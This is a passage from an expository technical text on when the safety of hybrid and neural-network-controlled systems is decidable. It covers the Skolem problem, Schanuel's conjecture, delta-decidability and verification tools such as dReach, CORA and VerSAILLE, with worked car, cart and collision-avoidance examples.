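*STORMED hybrid systems*, by Vladimerou, Prabhakar and colleagues, therefore allows variables to keep their values across jumps but requires the flows to always advance in some fixed direction. Together with further conditions on the guards, this limits the number of jumps, and a finite bisimulation exists again. The car is still outside this class, because its controller may change its decision any number of times within a metre.

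Even when a finite bisimulation exists, a program may not be able to find it. According to *Verification of Bounded Discrete Horizon Hybrid Automata*, which studies a similar class with a limited number of jumps, an algorithm can construct the bisimulation if the underlying o-minimal theory is decidable. Tarski proved that real arithmetic is decidable, but nobody has proved the same for real arithmetic with exponentials without further assumptions.

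### Differential equations that compute

Safety can be undecidable even when the dynamics have no jumps or corners. Daniel Graça, Manuel Campagnolo and Jorge Buescu showed in the 2000s that polynomial ordinary differential equations can simulate any Turing machine. One group of variables holds the machine's current configuration, encoded as whole numbers, while a second group moves towards the next configuration. The two groups then swap roles. A sine wave times the swaps, and the polynomial equations x' = −y and y' = x can produce it. Smooth functions that pull each value towards the nearest whole number prevent errors from building up.

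The simulation's power comes from unbounded variables and unlimited time, not from unlimited precision, since it tolerates small disturbances. Fluids can also compute. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection from several hundred AI-generated mathematical results, lists a proof of universal computation in forced Navier–Stokes flows.

These results do not conflict with Platzer and Tan's procedure for deciding invariance, which only checks proposed invariants.

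### Linear systems and the continuous Skolem problem

Linear systems x' = Ax seem too simple to simulate a computer, and no one has found a way to make them do so. But no general algorithm is known for deciding whether they are safe.

If the boundary of the unsafe region is a plane, or a hyperplane when there are more than three variables, let f(t) be the system's signed distance from it at time t. For a linear system, f is a sum of products of polynomials, exponentials and sines. In *On the Skolem Problem for Continuous Linear Dynamical Systems*, Chonev, Ouaknine and Worrell (2015) study whether such a function has a zero in a given time interval. This question is called the continuous Skolem problem. The coefficients and initial values must be algebraic numbers, which are roots of polynomials with rational coefficients.

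For a bounded interval, a numerical method almost works. A program samples f at many points and uses a bound on the slope of f to enclose it between two zigzag lines at most δ apart. If both lines stay on the same side of zero throughout the interval, f has no zero. If both lines are above zero at one time and below zero at another, f has a zero between those times. Otherwise, the program halves δ and tries again.

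Apart from zeros at the ends of the interval, this fails only if f touches zero without crossing it. The function 2 + 2 cos t touches zero at t = π. However small δ becomes, the zigzag lines enclose zero there, so the program never stops. It cannot distinguish this function from 2.000001 + 2 cos t, which stays above zero, until it is accurate to about a millionth, and it has no way to determine when further refinement is useless.

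Chonev and colleagues solve the bounded problem under the assumption that Schanuel's conjecture is true. This conjecture from number theory concerns complex numbers a₁, …, aₙ that are linearly independent over the rationals, meaning that none is a sum of rational multiples of the others. It states that among

    a₁, …, aₙ, e^a₁, …, e^aₙ

there are at least n numbers that no polynomial equation with rational coefficients connects. Roughly, numbers and their exponentials have no algebraic relations except the obvious ones. With a₁ = 1 and a₂ = iπ, for instance, the exponentials are e and −1, and the conjecture implies that no such equation connects e and π.

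The algorithm treats f as a polynomial in t and several exponentials, and splits it into factors. If the conjecture holds, two factors with nothing in common are never zero at the same time, except possibly at t = 0. A real-valued factor that touched zero would be zero together with its own rate of change, which the conjecture excludes, so the numerical method works for it. Touching can still result from repeated factors, and the algebra reveals these in advance. In the example,

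    2 + 2 cos t  =  e^(−it) · (1 + e^(it))²

the square explains why the function touches zero and does not cross it. The method gives no limit on the running time, because nobody can say beforehand how much precision it will need.

### Why unlimited time is harder

Over unlimited time, the frequencies in f matter. Chonev and colleagues reduce the problem to a bounded one if all frequencies are rational multiples of a single one. They can also do so if there are two independent frequencies and the system has no repeated eigenvalues. Beyond that, a solution would require a breakthrough in number theory. Take an irrational algebraic number α, a positive constant c and

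    f(t)  =  t² · (2 − cos t − cos αt) − c

The bracket is close to zero when both cosines are close to 1, which happens near t = 2πk if αk is close to a whole number m. At its lowest point there, f is roughly a constant times (k·|αk − m|)², minus c. So whether f reaches zero at some late time depends on how small k·|αk − m| can become, which depends on how well fractions approximate α. Chonev and colleagues write that essentially nothing is known about this when α is a root of a polynomial of degree three or higher.

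*On the Decidability of Reachability in Continuous Time Linear Time-Invariant Systems* (2020) defines a variant of the problem that counts only true crossings of the boundary, not states that merely touch it. According to the paper, this variant is probably essentially as hard, because the obstacle from approximation theory remains.

Stable feedback loops are much easier to decide. If every motion dies out and the equilibrium lies off the boundary, f approaches a value other than zero. A program can then calculate a time after which f cannot reach zero, so only the period before that time needs checking. The difficult cases are undamped systems, such as a flexible structure with several vibrations that never fade.

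If a controller acts at exact intervals, a linear system becomes a repeated multiplication by a fixed matrix. Asking whether the state ever lands on a hyperplane is then the original Skolem problem, which concerns zeros in sequences such as

    u(n+k)  =  a₁·u(n+k−1) + … + aₖ·u(n)

Algorithms exist for orders up to k = 4. *On the Subspace Orbit Problem and the Simultaneous Skolem Problem* (2026) notes that the question is open for order 5, even with rational numbers.

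### Tarski's question about exponentials

Tarski proved that the theory of real arithmetic is decidable, then asked whether it remains decidable when the function e^x is added. If it does, a program could construct the finite bisimulations of o-minimal systems with exponentials. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that the theory with e^x is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture holds for real numbers. They also showed that decidability is equivalent to a statement about exponential equations that is weaker than Schanuel's conjecture, so any proof of decidability would also prove a theorem in number theory.

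Adding sine on the whole real line makes the theory undecidable. The equation sin πx = 0 defines the integers, so the theory can express whether any polynomial equation with integer coefficients has an integer solution, and no algorithm can decide this for all such equations. On a bounded interval, sine has only finitely many zeros, so this argument no longer applies, and Schanuel's conjecture again implies decidability.

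*On Decidability of Time-bounded Reachability in CTMDPs* (2020) applies this to random systems in which a controller chooses among actions and waiting times follow exponential distributions. Its decidability results for general policies assume the conjecture. For a fixed policy that depends only on the present state, as many trained policies do, the problem is decidable without the conjecture.

AI systems solved many famous problems in 2026, but apparently not the Skolem problem, Schanuel's conjecture or Tarski's question. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI published 372 results in October, from about 4,000 open problems it had posed to a model. The selection in *OpenAI Math Collection*, which covers only part of the release, includes Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals but none of these three. Its closest entry concerns real arithmetic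 without exponentials. The entry shows that deciding the truth of sentences of the form "there exist … such that for all …" is in the counting hierarchy, whose problems need only polynomial memory.

Other work from the same year also treats the questions as open. In *Conjectural Decidability of the Skolem Problem*, Luca, Ouaknine and Worrell (2026) prove that the discrete problem is decidable if a strengthened version of Cramér's conjecture on the gaps between prime numbers is true. *Constant-Depth Rational-Weight GNNs and their Connection to Schanuel's Conjecture* (2026), an October paper on graph neural networks, still relies on Schanuel's conjecture.

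### Answers with a tolerance

Engineers rarely need to distinguish a car that stops exactly at the line from one that crosses it by a billionth of a millimetre. *Delta-Decidability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) formalizes this idea in a theorem about formulas that may contain exponentials, sines, solutions of well-behaved differential equations and any other function that a computer can approximate to arbitrary precision. Every quantified variable must range over a bounded interval.

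The user chooses a positive tolerance δ. The δ-strengthening of a formula replaces each condition p ≥ 0 with p ≥ δ, and each p > 0 with p > δ. The algorithm always halts with one of two answers:

- The formula is true.
- The δ-strengthening of the formula is false.

Both can be correct at once, and the algorithm may then give either.

The proof turns the whole formula into one number. "And" becomes a minimum, "or" a maximum, "for all" a minimum over an interval and "there exists" a maximum over an interval. If this number is positive, the formula is true, and if it is less than δ, the strengthened formula is false. No algorithm can always tell whether a computable number is exactly zero, but an algorithm can calculate this number to within δ/4 and compare the result with δ/2. If the result is at least δ/2, the number is positive; otherwise, it is less than δ.

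Take the coasting car with drag, which starts at 20 metres per second with k = 0.1. After t seconds it has travelled 200(1 − e^(−0.1t)) metres, which is 126.42 metres after ten seconds. Suppose the formula says that it stays behind a line at distance m for ten seconds:

    ∀t ∈ [0, 10]:  m − 200(1 − e^(−0.1t)) ≥ 0

With δ = 0.5, the answers are:

| Line at | Smallest distance from the line | Stays behind it? | Stays at least 0.5 m behind it? | Possible answers |
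|---|---|---|---|---|
| 127 m | 0.58 m | yes | yes | "true" |
| 126.6 m | 0.18 m | yes | no | either |
| 126 m | −0.42 m | no | no | "strengthening false" |

The answer "true" is therefore an exact guarantee. The other answer means only that the car crosses the line or comes closer to it than half a metre, so it can be a false alarm. A smaller δ narrows the range of distances in which false alarms can occur. If the car just touches the line, so that the distance is exactly zero, this method cannot return "true" for any positive δ.

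The tolerance applies to the numbers in the formula, whatever they stand for. If someone writes the same distances in kilometres and leaves δ at 0.5, the tolerance grows to 500 metres.

Gao, Avigad and Clarke call a formula δ-robust if relaxing it by δ does not change its truth value. For such formulas, the algorithm gives the exact answer. But wherever truth is undecidable, so is robustness, so no general test can determine in advance whether a formula is robust. For formulas with exponentials and sines whose only quantifiers are "there exists", the relaxed problem is NP-complete, whereas the exact problem is undecidable if sine is allowed on an unbounded domain.

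### Tolerances in hybrid systems

*Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (Gao, Kong and colleagues, 2014) applies the theorem to runs with a limited number of jumps and a limited time in each mode. The tool dReach returns "safe" or "δ-unsafe". In this version the tolerance loosens every part of the model, including guards, resets and the equations that link the start of a motion to its end. For a bouncing ball, the height and velocity at the end of each flight and the speed after each bounce may each be off by δ. These errors can accumulate, so a δ-unsafe run over twenty bounces may end much further than δ from any real run.

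On a desktop computer of the time, dReach gave these results:

| Model | Jumps | Variables in the formula | δ | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart muscle cell, 8 modes | 7 | 101 | 0.001 | 10 s |
| Heart muscle cell, 8 modes | 23 | 293 | 0.001 | 135 s |
| Quadcopter | 3 | 161 | 0.01 | 14 s |
| Bouncing ball with air drag | 10 | 66 | 0.01 | 8 s |
| Bouncing ball with air drag | 20 | 126 | 0.01 | 39 s |

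The number of variables is a poor predictor of dReach's running time. It did not finish in reasonable time on a polynomial system with only three variables because its enclosures of the solution grew too fast. A competing tool handled the same system efficiently.

Functions that a computer can approximate in this sense must be continuous. A controller that switches abruptly from full throttle to full braking is discontinuous, so the model has to represent the switch as a jump between modes. Neural networks with exponential activations are functions that a computer can approximate in this sense.

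### Why time and variables need bounds

Allowing a tolerance does not make safety decidable when time is unbounded. Suppose a polynomial differential equation simulates a computer, and one variable rises from 0 to 1 when the computer halts. A tolerance of 0.1 is too small to hide the rise, but no algorithm can determine in general whether it will ever happen. Over a bounded time, finitely many samples and a limit on the slope are enough to determine the variable's maximum to any accuracy, but over unlimited time, any finite number of samples leaves an infinite stretch unexamined.

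Unbounded variables cause the same problem even when nothing moves. The equation x³ + y³ + z³ = 42 has an integer solution, found in 2019, in which all three numbers have 17 digits. A search limited to 16 digits would have missed it, and no algorithm can calculate how far to search for every equation of this kind. Allowing a tolerance of 0.1 makes no difference, because the two sides are integers and so are either equal or differ by at least 1.

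A bounded answer covers only a limited period. With the line at 150 metres, the coasting car is safe for ten seconds by a wide margin, but it crosses the line after 13.9 seconds. To establish safety for the whole journey, a bounded answer has to be combined with an invariant or with a fallback action at the end of the period.

If the machine itself is noisy, safety can sometimes be decided without a limit on time. The automaton made of clocks represents a counter value of 10 as 0.00098 and 11 as 0.00049, so errors of 0.001 make them indistinguishable. Martin Fränzle applied this idea to hybrid systems with polynomial dynamics in 1999. If the variables are bounded and noise can shift the state by some minimum amount in every step, the set of reachable states must gain a minimum volume each time it grows. It can grow only finitely many times in a bounded space, so the calculation ends. But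 Gao, Kong and colleagues point out that a slightly different definition of noise leaves the problem as hard as before.

### Where common control problems fall

The table assigns typical control problems to the classes. "Undecidable" applies to the class as a whole, so it may still be possible to determine whether a particular system in it is safe, as with the car in the last row.

| Class | Is safety decidable? | Typical problem |
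|---|---|---|
| Timed automata | yes | minimum time between two valve movements |
| Initialised rectangular automata | yes | tank with uncertain flow whose valve switches at fixed levels |
| Clocks and one stopwatch | no | total running time of a task that others can interrupt |
| Constant velocity per zone, plane | yes | floor robot with one velocity in each zone |
| Constant velocity per zone, space | no | drone with one velocity in each zone |
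| O-minimal systems in real arithmetic | yes | cart that stops at a fixed station before each new movement |
| O-minimal systems with exponentials | if Schanuel's conjecture holds; some cases without it | thermostat that switches at fixed temperatures |
| Linear, no jumps, bounded time | if Schanuel's conjecture holds | linear autopilot during a manoeuvre of known length |
| Linear, no jumps, unlimited time | open; reducible to bounded time if all motion dies out away from the boundary | undamped structure with several vibrations |
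| Polynomial differential equations, unlimited time | no | aircraft with a detailed aerodynamic model |
| Continuous computable dynamics, bounded time, jumps and variables | up to a tolerance δ | quadcopter during the next few seconds |
| Solvable equations, values kept at jumps, unlimited jumps | no | car that must stop before a line, proved safe with an invariant |

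## What changes when the neural network is part of the proof?

The safety proof for the car covers every controller that stays within certain limits. To verify one particular neural network, the proof has to replace this unspecified controller with the function the network computes. For the most common networks, real arithmetic can express that function without multiplying variables, but the number of cases makes verification difficult.

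### A two-neuron controller as a formula

A neural network consists of layers of units, or neurons. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds them up along with a constant, and applies an activation function to the result z. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z). A ReLU is on and outputs z when z is positive, and is otherwise off and outputs zero.

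Two ReLUs are enough to control the car that must stop before a line. The car is d metres from the line, drives at v metres per second, brakes at up to 5 metres per second squared and accelerates at up to 3. The network is

    h₁ = max(0, d − 2v)
    h₂ = max(0, d − 2v − 8)
    a  = −5 + h₁ − h₂

The car brakes fully while d ≤ 2v, brakes less as the free road gets longer, and accelerates fully once d reaches 2v + 8. In real arithmetic, the first unit is

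    (d − 2v ≤ 0 ∧ h₁ = 0)  ∨  (d − 2v > 0 ∧ h₁ = d − 2v)

The second unit has the same form. Both units and the equation for a, joined by "and", give a formula N that describes the whole controller. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) defines a ReLU with input z and output h as (h = z ↔ z > 0) ∧ (h = 0 ↔ z ≤ 0). Taken literally, this has no solution at z = 0, so a verifier that used it could miss a counterexample there.

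The earlier model of the car allowed only full braking and full acceleration. This network also needs the values in between, so the model's controller becomes

    a := ∗;  ?(−5 ≤ a ≤ 3  ∧  10d ≥ v² + (a + 5)(0.03 + 0.2v))

for a reaction time of a tenth of a second. At a = 3 the test is the old condition for accelerating, and at a = −5 it is the invariant v² ≤ 10d. The old induction also works for every value in between. The network is therefore safe if no state satisfies

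    v² ≤ 10d  ∧  N  ∧  10d < v² + (a + 5)(0.03 + 0.2v)

that is, if it never fails the test while the invariant holds.

This can be checked by hand for speeds from 0 to 20. If d ≤ 2v, then a = −5, and the formula requires both v² ≤ 10d and 10d < v², which is impossible. If d > 2v, then a + 5 is at most d − 2v, so 10d is at least 20v + 10(a + 5). Since 20v is at least v² and 10 is more than 0.03 + 0.2v, the test succeeds.

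At higher speeds the network is unsafe. At 30 metres per second and 91 metres from the line, the car could still stop in 90 metres, but the network commands full acceleration. A tenth of a second later, the car needs 91.8 metres to stop and has 88 left.

### Counting the cases

Two ReLUs have four patterns of on and off. In this network, one pattern is impossible because h₂ cannot be on while h₁ is off. With n ReLUs, there are up to 2ⁿ patterns.

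The standard test problem comes from ACAS Xu, a version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. An early prototype used 45 networks to advise on turns, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs in six layers. The 300 ReLUs in one network have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, conceivable on/off patterns, but most never occur because the network has only five inputs. Fifty hyperplanes divide five-dimensional space into at most 2.4 million regions, and each layer of 50 units can split each existing region into at most that many pieces. Six layers therefore produce at most 1.8 × 10³⁸ patterns, which is still far too many to list.

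Isac and colleagues recall that verifying ReLU networks against linear conditions is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because a correct guess of the pattern leaves only linear inequalities, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. It is NP-hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Let each input lie between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for "true". The clause "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" becomes the unit

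    max(0, x₂ − x₁ − x₃)

which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The expression x − max(0, 2x − 1) is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1, so it excludes values in between. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes all these expressions zero.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 100 such puzzles with up to 100 variables. The answers are known in advance, so the benchmark can expose bugs in verifiers. In another benchmark, every problem has a well-hidden counterexample, so any verifier that claims to have proved the property is mistaken. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one.

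### How verifiers avoid most cases

Current verifiers use branch and bound. They compute bounds on the network's output for a whole region of inputs, and split the region only if these bounds are too loose to show whether the property holds.

Many units need no case distinction. If the two-neuron car is between 0 and 10 metres from the line and drives at 10 to 20 metres per second, then d − 2v lies between −40 and −10, so both units are off throughout this region and the car brakes fully.

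Now let d lie between 40 and 50 and v between 18 and 20. Then z = d − 2v ranges from 0 to 14, so h₁ = z, but h₂ may be on or off. Simple interval arithmetic bounds h₁ between 0 and 14 and h₂ between 0 and 6, which gives a range for a of −11 to 9. The true range is −5 to 3. The computed range is too wide because interval arithmetic combines the largest h₁ with the smallest h₂, although both units depend on the same z.

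Linear bounds keep this connection. The function h₂ = max(0, z − 8) lies above every line α(z − 8) with α between 0 and 1, and below the straight line that joins its values at the two ends of the range, which is 3z/7. This gives

    −5 + z − 3z/7  ≤  a  ≤  −5 + z − α(z − 8)

The left side is at least −5. With α = 1 the right side is exactly 3, so both bounds are exact and no split is needed. The winner of the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN, adjusts a slope α for each undecided unit by gradient ascent, in many regions at once on a graphics card. If the bounds are still too loose, it divides the input region or treats "unit on" and "unit off" as separate cases. The β in its name refers to how it includes these decisions in later bounds. The runner-up, NeuralSAT, also records any combination of decisions that leads to a contradiction and never tries it again.

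According to Kaulen and colleagues, the 186 ACAS Xu problems originally took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. The 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds for each. It also included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but the verifier only had to show that small changes to a given picture do not change the classifier's answer. A controller has to be safe in every state it can reach, so the size of the largest network in the competition is weak evidence of how large a controller a tool can verify.

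### Sigmoid and tanh

Some controllers use smooth activation functions, such as the sigmoid

    σ(z) = e^z / (e^z + 1)

or the closely related tanh. The equation y = σ(z) is equivalent to y(e^z + 1) = e^z. Formulas about such networks therefore belong to real arithmetic with exponentials, and whether that theory is decidable is Tarski's open question.

This alone would not show that the networks are as hard as the theory, because they might use only an easy part of it. Isac and colleagues prove that an algorithm for networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and the less common activation ln(1 + max(0, z)) exists if and only if the theory is decidable. The harder direction rests on an identity for 0 < x < 1:

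    ln x  =  σ⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + ln(1 + x)

A query can express an inverse such as σ⁻¹(x) by requiring an input for which the unit outputs x. It can therefore express logarithms, and also products, because ln(ab) = ln a + ln b for positive a and b. Products and logarithms are enough to encode Tarski's question. This encoding is still unproved for networks with only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, because the proof needs the logarithmic activation. *Verisig* (2018) shows that the problem is decidable for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer, under mild assumptions, and for deeper ones if Schanuel's conjecture holds.

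In practice, verifiers enclose the sigmoid between straight lines, as they do with a ReLU. Allowing a small tolerance in the output makes the problem decidable, and Isac and colleagues cite a proof that it is then NP-complete, as it is for ReLU networks. The open question mainly concerns cases where the network's output exactly reaches the limit.

### Following the machine step by step

A statement about the network's inputs and outputs does not show where the machine goes, so closed-loop reachability tools analyze the network and the physics in turn. Starting from a set of initial states, they compute a set containing every action the network could output in the first control period, then a set containing every state the machine could reach under those actions. That set of states becomes the starting set for the next period. If none of the computed sets of states includes an unsafe state,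 the machine is safe for the length of time analyzed.

Enclosures tend to grow even when the machine settles. Suppose a controller moves a cart by u = −x/2 in every round, so that its distance from zero halves. If x lies between −1 and 1, then u lies between −1/2 and 1/2. A tool that keeps only these two intervals does not record that u always points towards zero, so it computes that x + u lies between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten rounds it allows distances up to 58, while the real cart is within 0.001 of zero.

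Rotation causes a different loss. When a square is turned by 45 degrees, the smallest upright square that contains it is 1.41 times as wide. Replacing the square with this larger one after each eighth of a turn makes it 16 times as wide after one full turn. Dividing the same turn into 63 smaller steps makes it about 300 times as wide, because every replacement adds some width.

The tools in the *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) reduce both losses by keeping formulas instead of plain boxes. CROWN-Reach, for example, describes the network's output by linear functions of the state and inserts them into a Taylor model of the motion, which is a polynomial plus an interval for its error. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which have curved boundaries and record how the variables depend on each other. If the enclosure is still too wide, the tools divide the starting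 set and follow each part separately.

The 2026 competition had 12 benchmarks. The networks had at most five hidden layers and fewer than a thousand units. The table gives the time to a proof for some of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden layers | Period covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 of 20 units | 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
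| Steering a simple car | 4 | 1 of 500 | 10 s | 8 s | 11 s | 7 s |
| Robot near an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 2 of 64 | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | no proof |
| The same, trained on sets of states | 4 | 2 of 64 | 6 s | 2 s | 22 s | 8 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 of 64 | 5 s | 33 s | 58 min | no proof |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 of 256 | 40 s | no proof | not listed | no proof |

For the robot, CORA verified the second network about 180 times faster than the first because the second had learned from whole sets of nearby states instead of single points.

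CROWN-Reach had to split the quadrotor's starting states into 1,024 subsets. JuliaReach succeeded only when each of the six uncertain starting values was limited to a hundredth of its intended range, which shrinks the starting set to a trillionth of its intended volume. In the docking problem, the spacecraft behaves well in simulation, but CORA's enclosure "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the spacecraft's nonlinear speed limit.

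A pole balanced on a cart was also hard for most tools to verify. The network acts every 0.02 seconds, so a tool must evaluate it 500 times to cover ten seconds, and each evaluation can widen the enclosure. CORA verified this system only after reducing every starting range to 40% of its original size.

Finding a violation is much easier than proving that there is none, because one bad starting point is enough to show that the system is unsafe. For an airplane model with 12 variables, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each found an unsafe run in less than seven seconds.

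Whether a controller meets its specification can depend on when the network updates its action. Three of the tools prove that a single-pendulum controller satisfies its specification when the network holds each action until the next control period. The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the network adjusts its action continuously, and under this assumption the controller violates the specification.

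All these proofs cover only the period that was calculated. If an enclosure lay entirely inside an earlier one, the machine could only repeat behavior the tool had already checked, and the proof would hold for all time. But growing enclosures make this harder to achieve, and an exact invariant often leaves no room for error.

### From a dL proof to a question about the network

The two-neuron controller needed no enclosures, because the invariant already described which states are safe for all time. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, turn this idea into a general method, which they call VerSAILLE. It starts from a dL proof that some nondeterministic controller ctrl is safe, with a loop invariant J. ModelPlex derives the controller monitor M from ctrl. A network verifier then has to show that no input to the network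 satisfies

    J ∧ ¬M

where M compares the state before the decision with the network's output.

Without the network in the proof, M would check each decision while the machine runs, whereas VerSAILLE checks all decisions in advance. If the verifier finds no violation, the machine is safe for an unlimited number of rounds with this network in control. To state this as a theorem of dL, Teuber and colleagues represent the network by a hybrid program that makes exactly the same decisions, which they call its "nondeterministic mirror".

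The proof is again by induction over rounds. If J holds before a round, then the network's decision satisfies M, so J still holds after the round by the theorem about controller monitors.

Like any controller monitor, M works without a solution to the differential equations. After retraining, only the question about the network has to be answered again.

The theorem covers a wide class of activation functions, including the sigmoid. If the activation functions are piecewise polynomial, the question can be stated in real arithmetic and is decidable.

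Engineers can also restrict the proof to the range of states they trained the network on. The model then discards every run that leaves this range at the end of a round. For the two-neuron car, the guarantee would hold only while its speed is at most 20 metres per second. On an open road this network accelerates beyond that speed, so the car would also need a speed limit.

### Splitting a nonlinear question into linear ones

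The formula J ∧ ¬M usually contains squares, products and many conditions joined by "and" and "or". Off-the-shelf network verifiers accept only simple combinations of linear conditions. Mosaic, the second part of Teuber and colleagues' work, overcomes this limitation in four steps.

Mosaic linearises the problem by enclosing each nonlinear expression between piecewise-linear bounds. For speeds from 0 to 20, for instance, v² lies between 20v − 100 and 20v. Every counterexample to the original problem is also a counterexample to the relaxed one, so if the verifier finds none, the network is safe.

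Mosaic uses a logic solver to divide the inputs into regions that do not overlap, which Teuber and colleagues call azulejos, after the Portuguese tiles. For each region, it combines all the unsafe outputs into one query. Listing every combination of conditions separately would make the verifier analyse the same inputs repeatedly. One of the collision avoidance networks has up to 39 trillion combinations, but Mosaic needs only 19,000 queries.

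The verifier nnenum returns every region in which the relaxed question has a solution. Within each region, each ReLU stays either active or inactive, so the network reduces to a single linear function.

**Filter.** Mosaic inserts this linear function into the original, nonlinear question, and the solver Z3 determines whether a real counterexample remains.

The two-neuron car shows why the last step is necessary. At 10 metres per second and 15 metres from the line, the invariant holds and the network brakes fully, which is safe. But the relaxed question replaces the violation condition 10d < v² with 10d < 20v. This holds here because 150 < 200, so the verifier reports a counterexample. The network always outputs −5 in the region containing this counterexample. Substituting −5 into the original question gives v² ≤ 10d and 10d < v², which contradict each other, so the filter discards the region.

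With this step, Mosaic always gives the right answer for networks that consist of linear pieces, provided the question is polynomial. The expensive arithmetic involves only the network's inputs, not its units. For N units, I inputs and M conditions, Teuber and colleagues bound the worst-case time by roughly

    2^(M + N + 2^I)    instead of    2^(M + 2^(N + I))

for a direct encoding in real arithmetic. The number of units has moved out of the double exponent.

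### Cruise control and a zeppelin

Teuber and colleagues trained a network with four layers of 64 ReLUs to follow another car without hitting it. Their tool found unsafe actions for about 3% of the inputs. They then trained the network further, starting about 13% of the runs in the regions with counterexamples. After two rounds of this, the network was safe except when the cars were less than 8 centimetres apart and moving at nearly the same speed, a case that an emergency brake can handle. The final proof took 124 seconds and holds for trips of any length.

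General-purpose solvers failed on the same question. Z3 returned "unknown", Mathematica ran out of memory, and three other solvers had not finished after 12 hours. Teuber and colleagues ran four closed-loop tools on only 0.009% of the state space. One took 711 seconds to prove safety for a tenth of a second of operation, and the other three proved nothing. They also tried to use the successful tool to prove safety over unlimited time, by checking that no state inside the invariant leads outside it. The tool supported only linear boundaries, so they had to leave out states close to the invariant's curved edge. With one choice of settings, the check "verified" the original network, which is known to cause crashes.

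In another experiment, a network steered a zeppelin around an obstacle in gusty wind. After 1.4 million training steps, the zeppelin flew for 30,000 steps without crashing. Verification still found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the state space and confirmed concrete counterexamples in 72 regions. The dangerous sequences of gusts never occurred in the test flights because they were so unlikely under random wind.

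### Collision avoidance with counterexamples

The largest case study examines networks for vertical collision avoidance, which replace a table of advice like the one in ACAS X. Jeannin and colleagues had compared the ACAS X table with safe regions proved in dL, and Teuber and colleagues used the same regions as their specification. Each piece of advice that the pilot may already be following has its own network, with six layers of 45 ReLUs. The inputs are the height difference, the aircraft's own vertical speed and the time until the two aircraft meet horizontally. The analysis covers height differences up to 8,000 feet and times from 6 to 40 seconds, but only when the intruding aircraft is flying level.

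| Advice so far (speeds in feet per minute) | Result | Regions with counterexamples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | none | 21 min |
| Do not descend | safe | none | 17 min |
| Descend at 1,500 or more | unsafe | 49,428 | 5.5 h |
| Climb at 1,500 or more | unsafe | 34,658 | 5.2 h |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 | unsafe | 5,360 | 4.1 h |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 | unsafe | 11,323 | 4.9 h |
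| Strengthen descent to 2,500 | unsafe | 5,259 | 3.7 h |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 | unsafe | 7,846 | 4.5 h |

"Safe" means that the network's next advice never leads to a near collision if the encounter starts within the invariant. The result does not cover the "clear of conflict" message. For "do not climb", the linear approximation produced false counterexamples, and the proof was possible only with the filter.

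In one of the real counterexamples, the pilot is climbing at 1,500 feet per minute or more, as advised, when the network advises a descent at the same rate. Six seconds later the aircraft have a near collision. In another, the network repeats its advice to descend at 2,500 feet per minute, with the same result.

The number of regions doesn't measure risk, because a region is a set of states in which the same ReLUs are active, and it may be tiny or describe an encounter that hardly ever happens. As with the ACAS X table, later advice may also correct a bad action. But the list of regions is complete, so engineers can use it to retrain the network or to decide where a backup controller must take over. Even the networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" have counterexamples if the intruder climbs or descends.

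The closed-loop competition includes smaller networks for the same task, with five layers of 20 units. CORA and CROWN-Reach verify or refute each case in less than half a second, but each case covers only ten seconds, a single starting speed, a 4-foot range of height differences and a fixed rule for how the pilot reacts. VerSAILLE covers far more because someone had already found and proved the safe regions, and it can't be used for a machine without such a proof.

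### Training the certificate as well

When nobody knows an invariant, a second network can supply one. Let π be the controller and f the function that gives the state after one control period. A neural barrier function is a barrier certificate B in the form of a network. It is again at most zero in every starting state and positive in every unsafe one, but the condition on the motion now compares the states at the start and end of a control period:

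    B(x) ≤ 0  →  B(f(x, π(x))) ≤ 0        in every state

The states with B(x) ≤ 0 then form an invariant. For the cart whose distance from zero halves in every round, two ReLUs are enough:

    B(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) − 1

This is the distance from zero, minus 1. A cart that starts within 1 of zero stays there forever, although the interval enclosure allowed it to drift to 58. These conditions cover only the moments when the controller acts, so the motion between those moments needs a separate bound.

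A neural Lyapunov function V proves stability instead of safety. It must be zero at the desired resting point. At every other state x in the region, V(x) must be positive and V(f(x, π(x))) must be smaller than V(x).

Training and verification alternate. Training adjusts B or V, and often the controller too, until the conditions hold at many sample states. A verifier then searches all states for a violation. If it finds one, that state joins the samples and training continues. The loop ends with a proof when the verifier finds no violation, but it may never end if the network is too small for the task or the system is unsafe.

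In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023), Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues train a controller for systems with random disturbances together with a function V. V is never negative, is at most 1 in the starting states and is at least λ in the unsafe states, where λ > 1. Until the system reaches its target, the expected value of V must drop by at least a fixed amount at every step from a state where V is at most λ. A quantity that starts at or below 1, never becomes negative and does not rise on average has a probability of at most 1/λ of ever reaching λ. For λ = 20, the system therefore has a probability of at least 95% of reaching its target without entering an unsafe state. Žikelić and colleagues prove a tighter bound on the risk, which matters when a system has to complete many such tasks in a row, because the risks add up.

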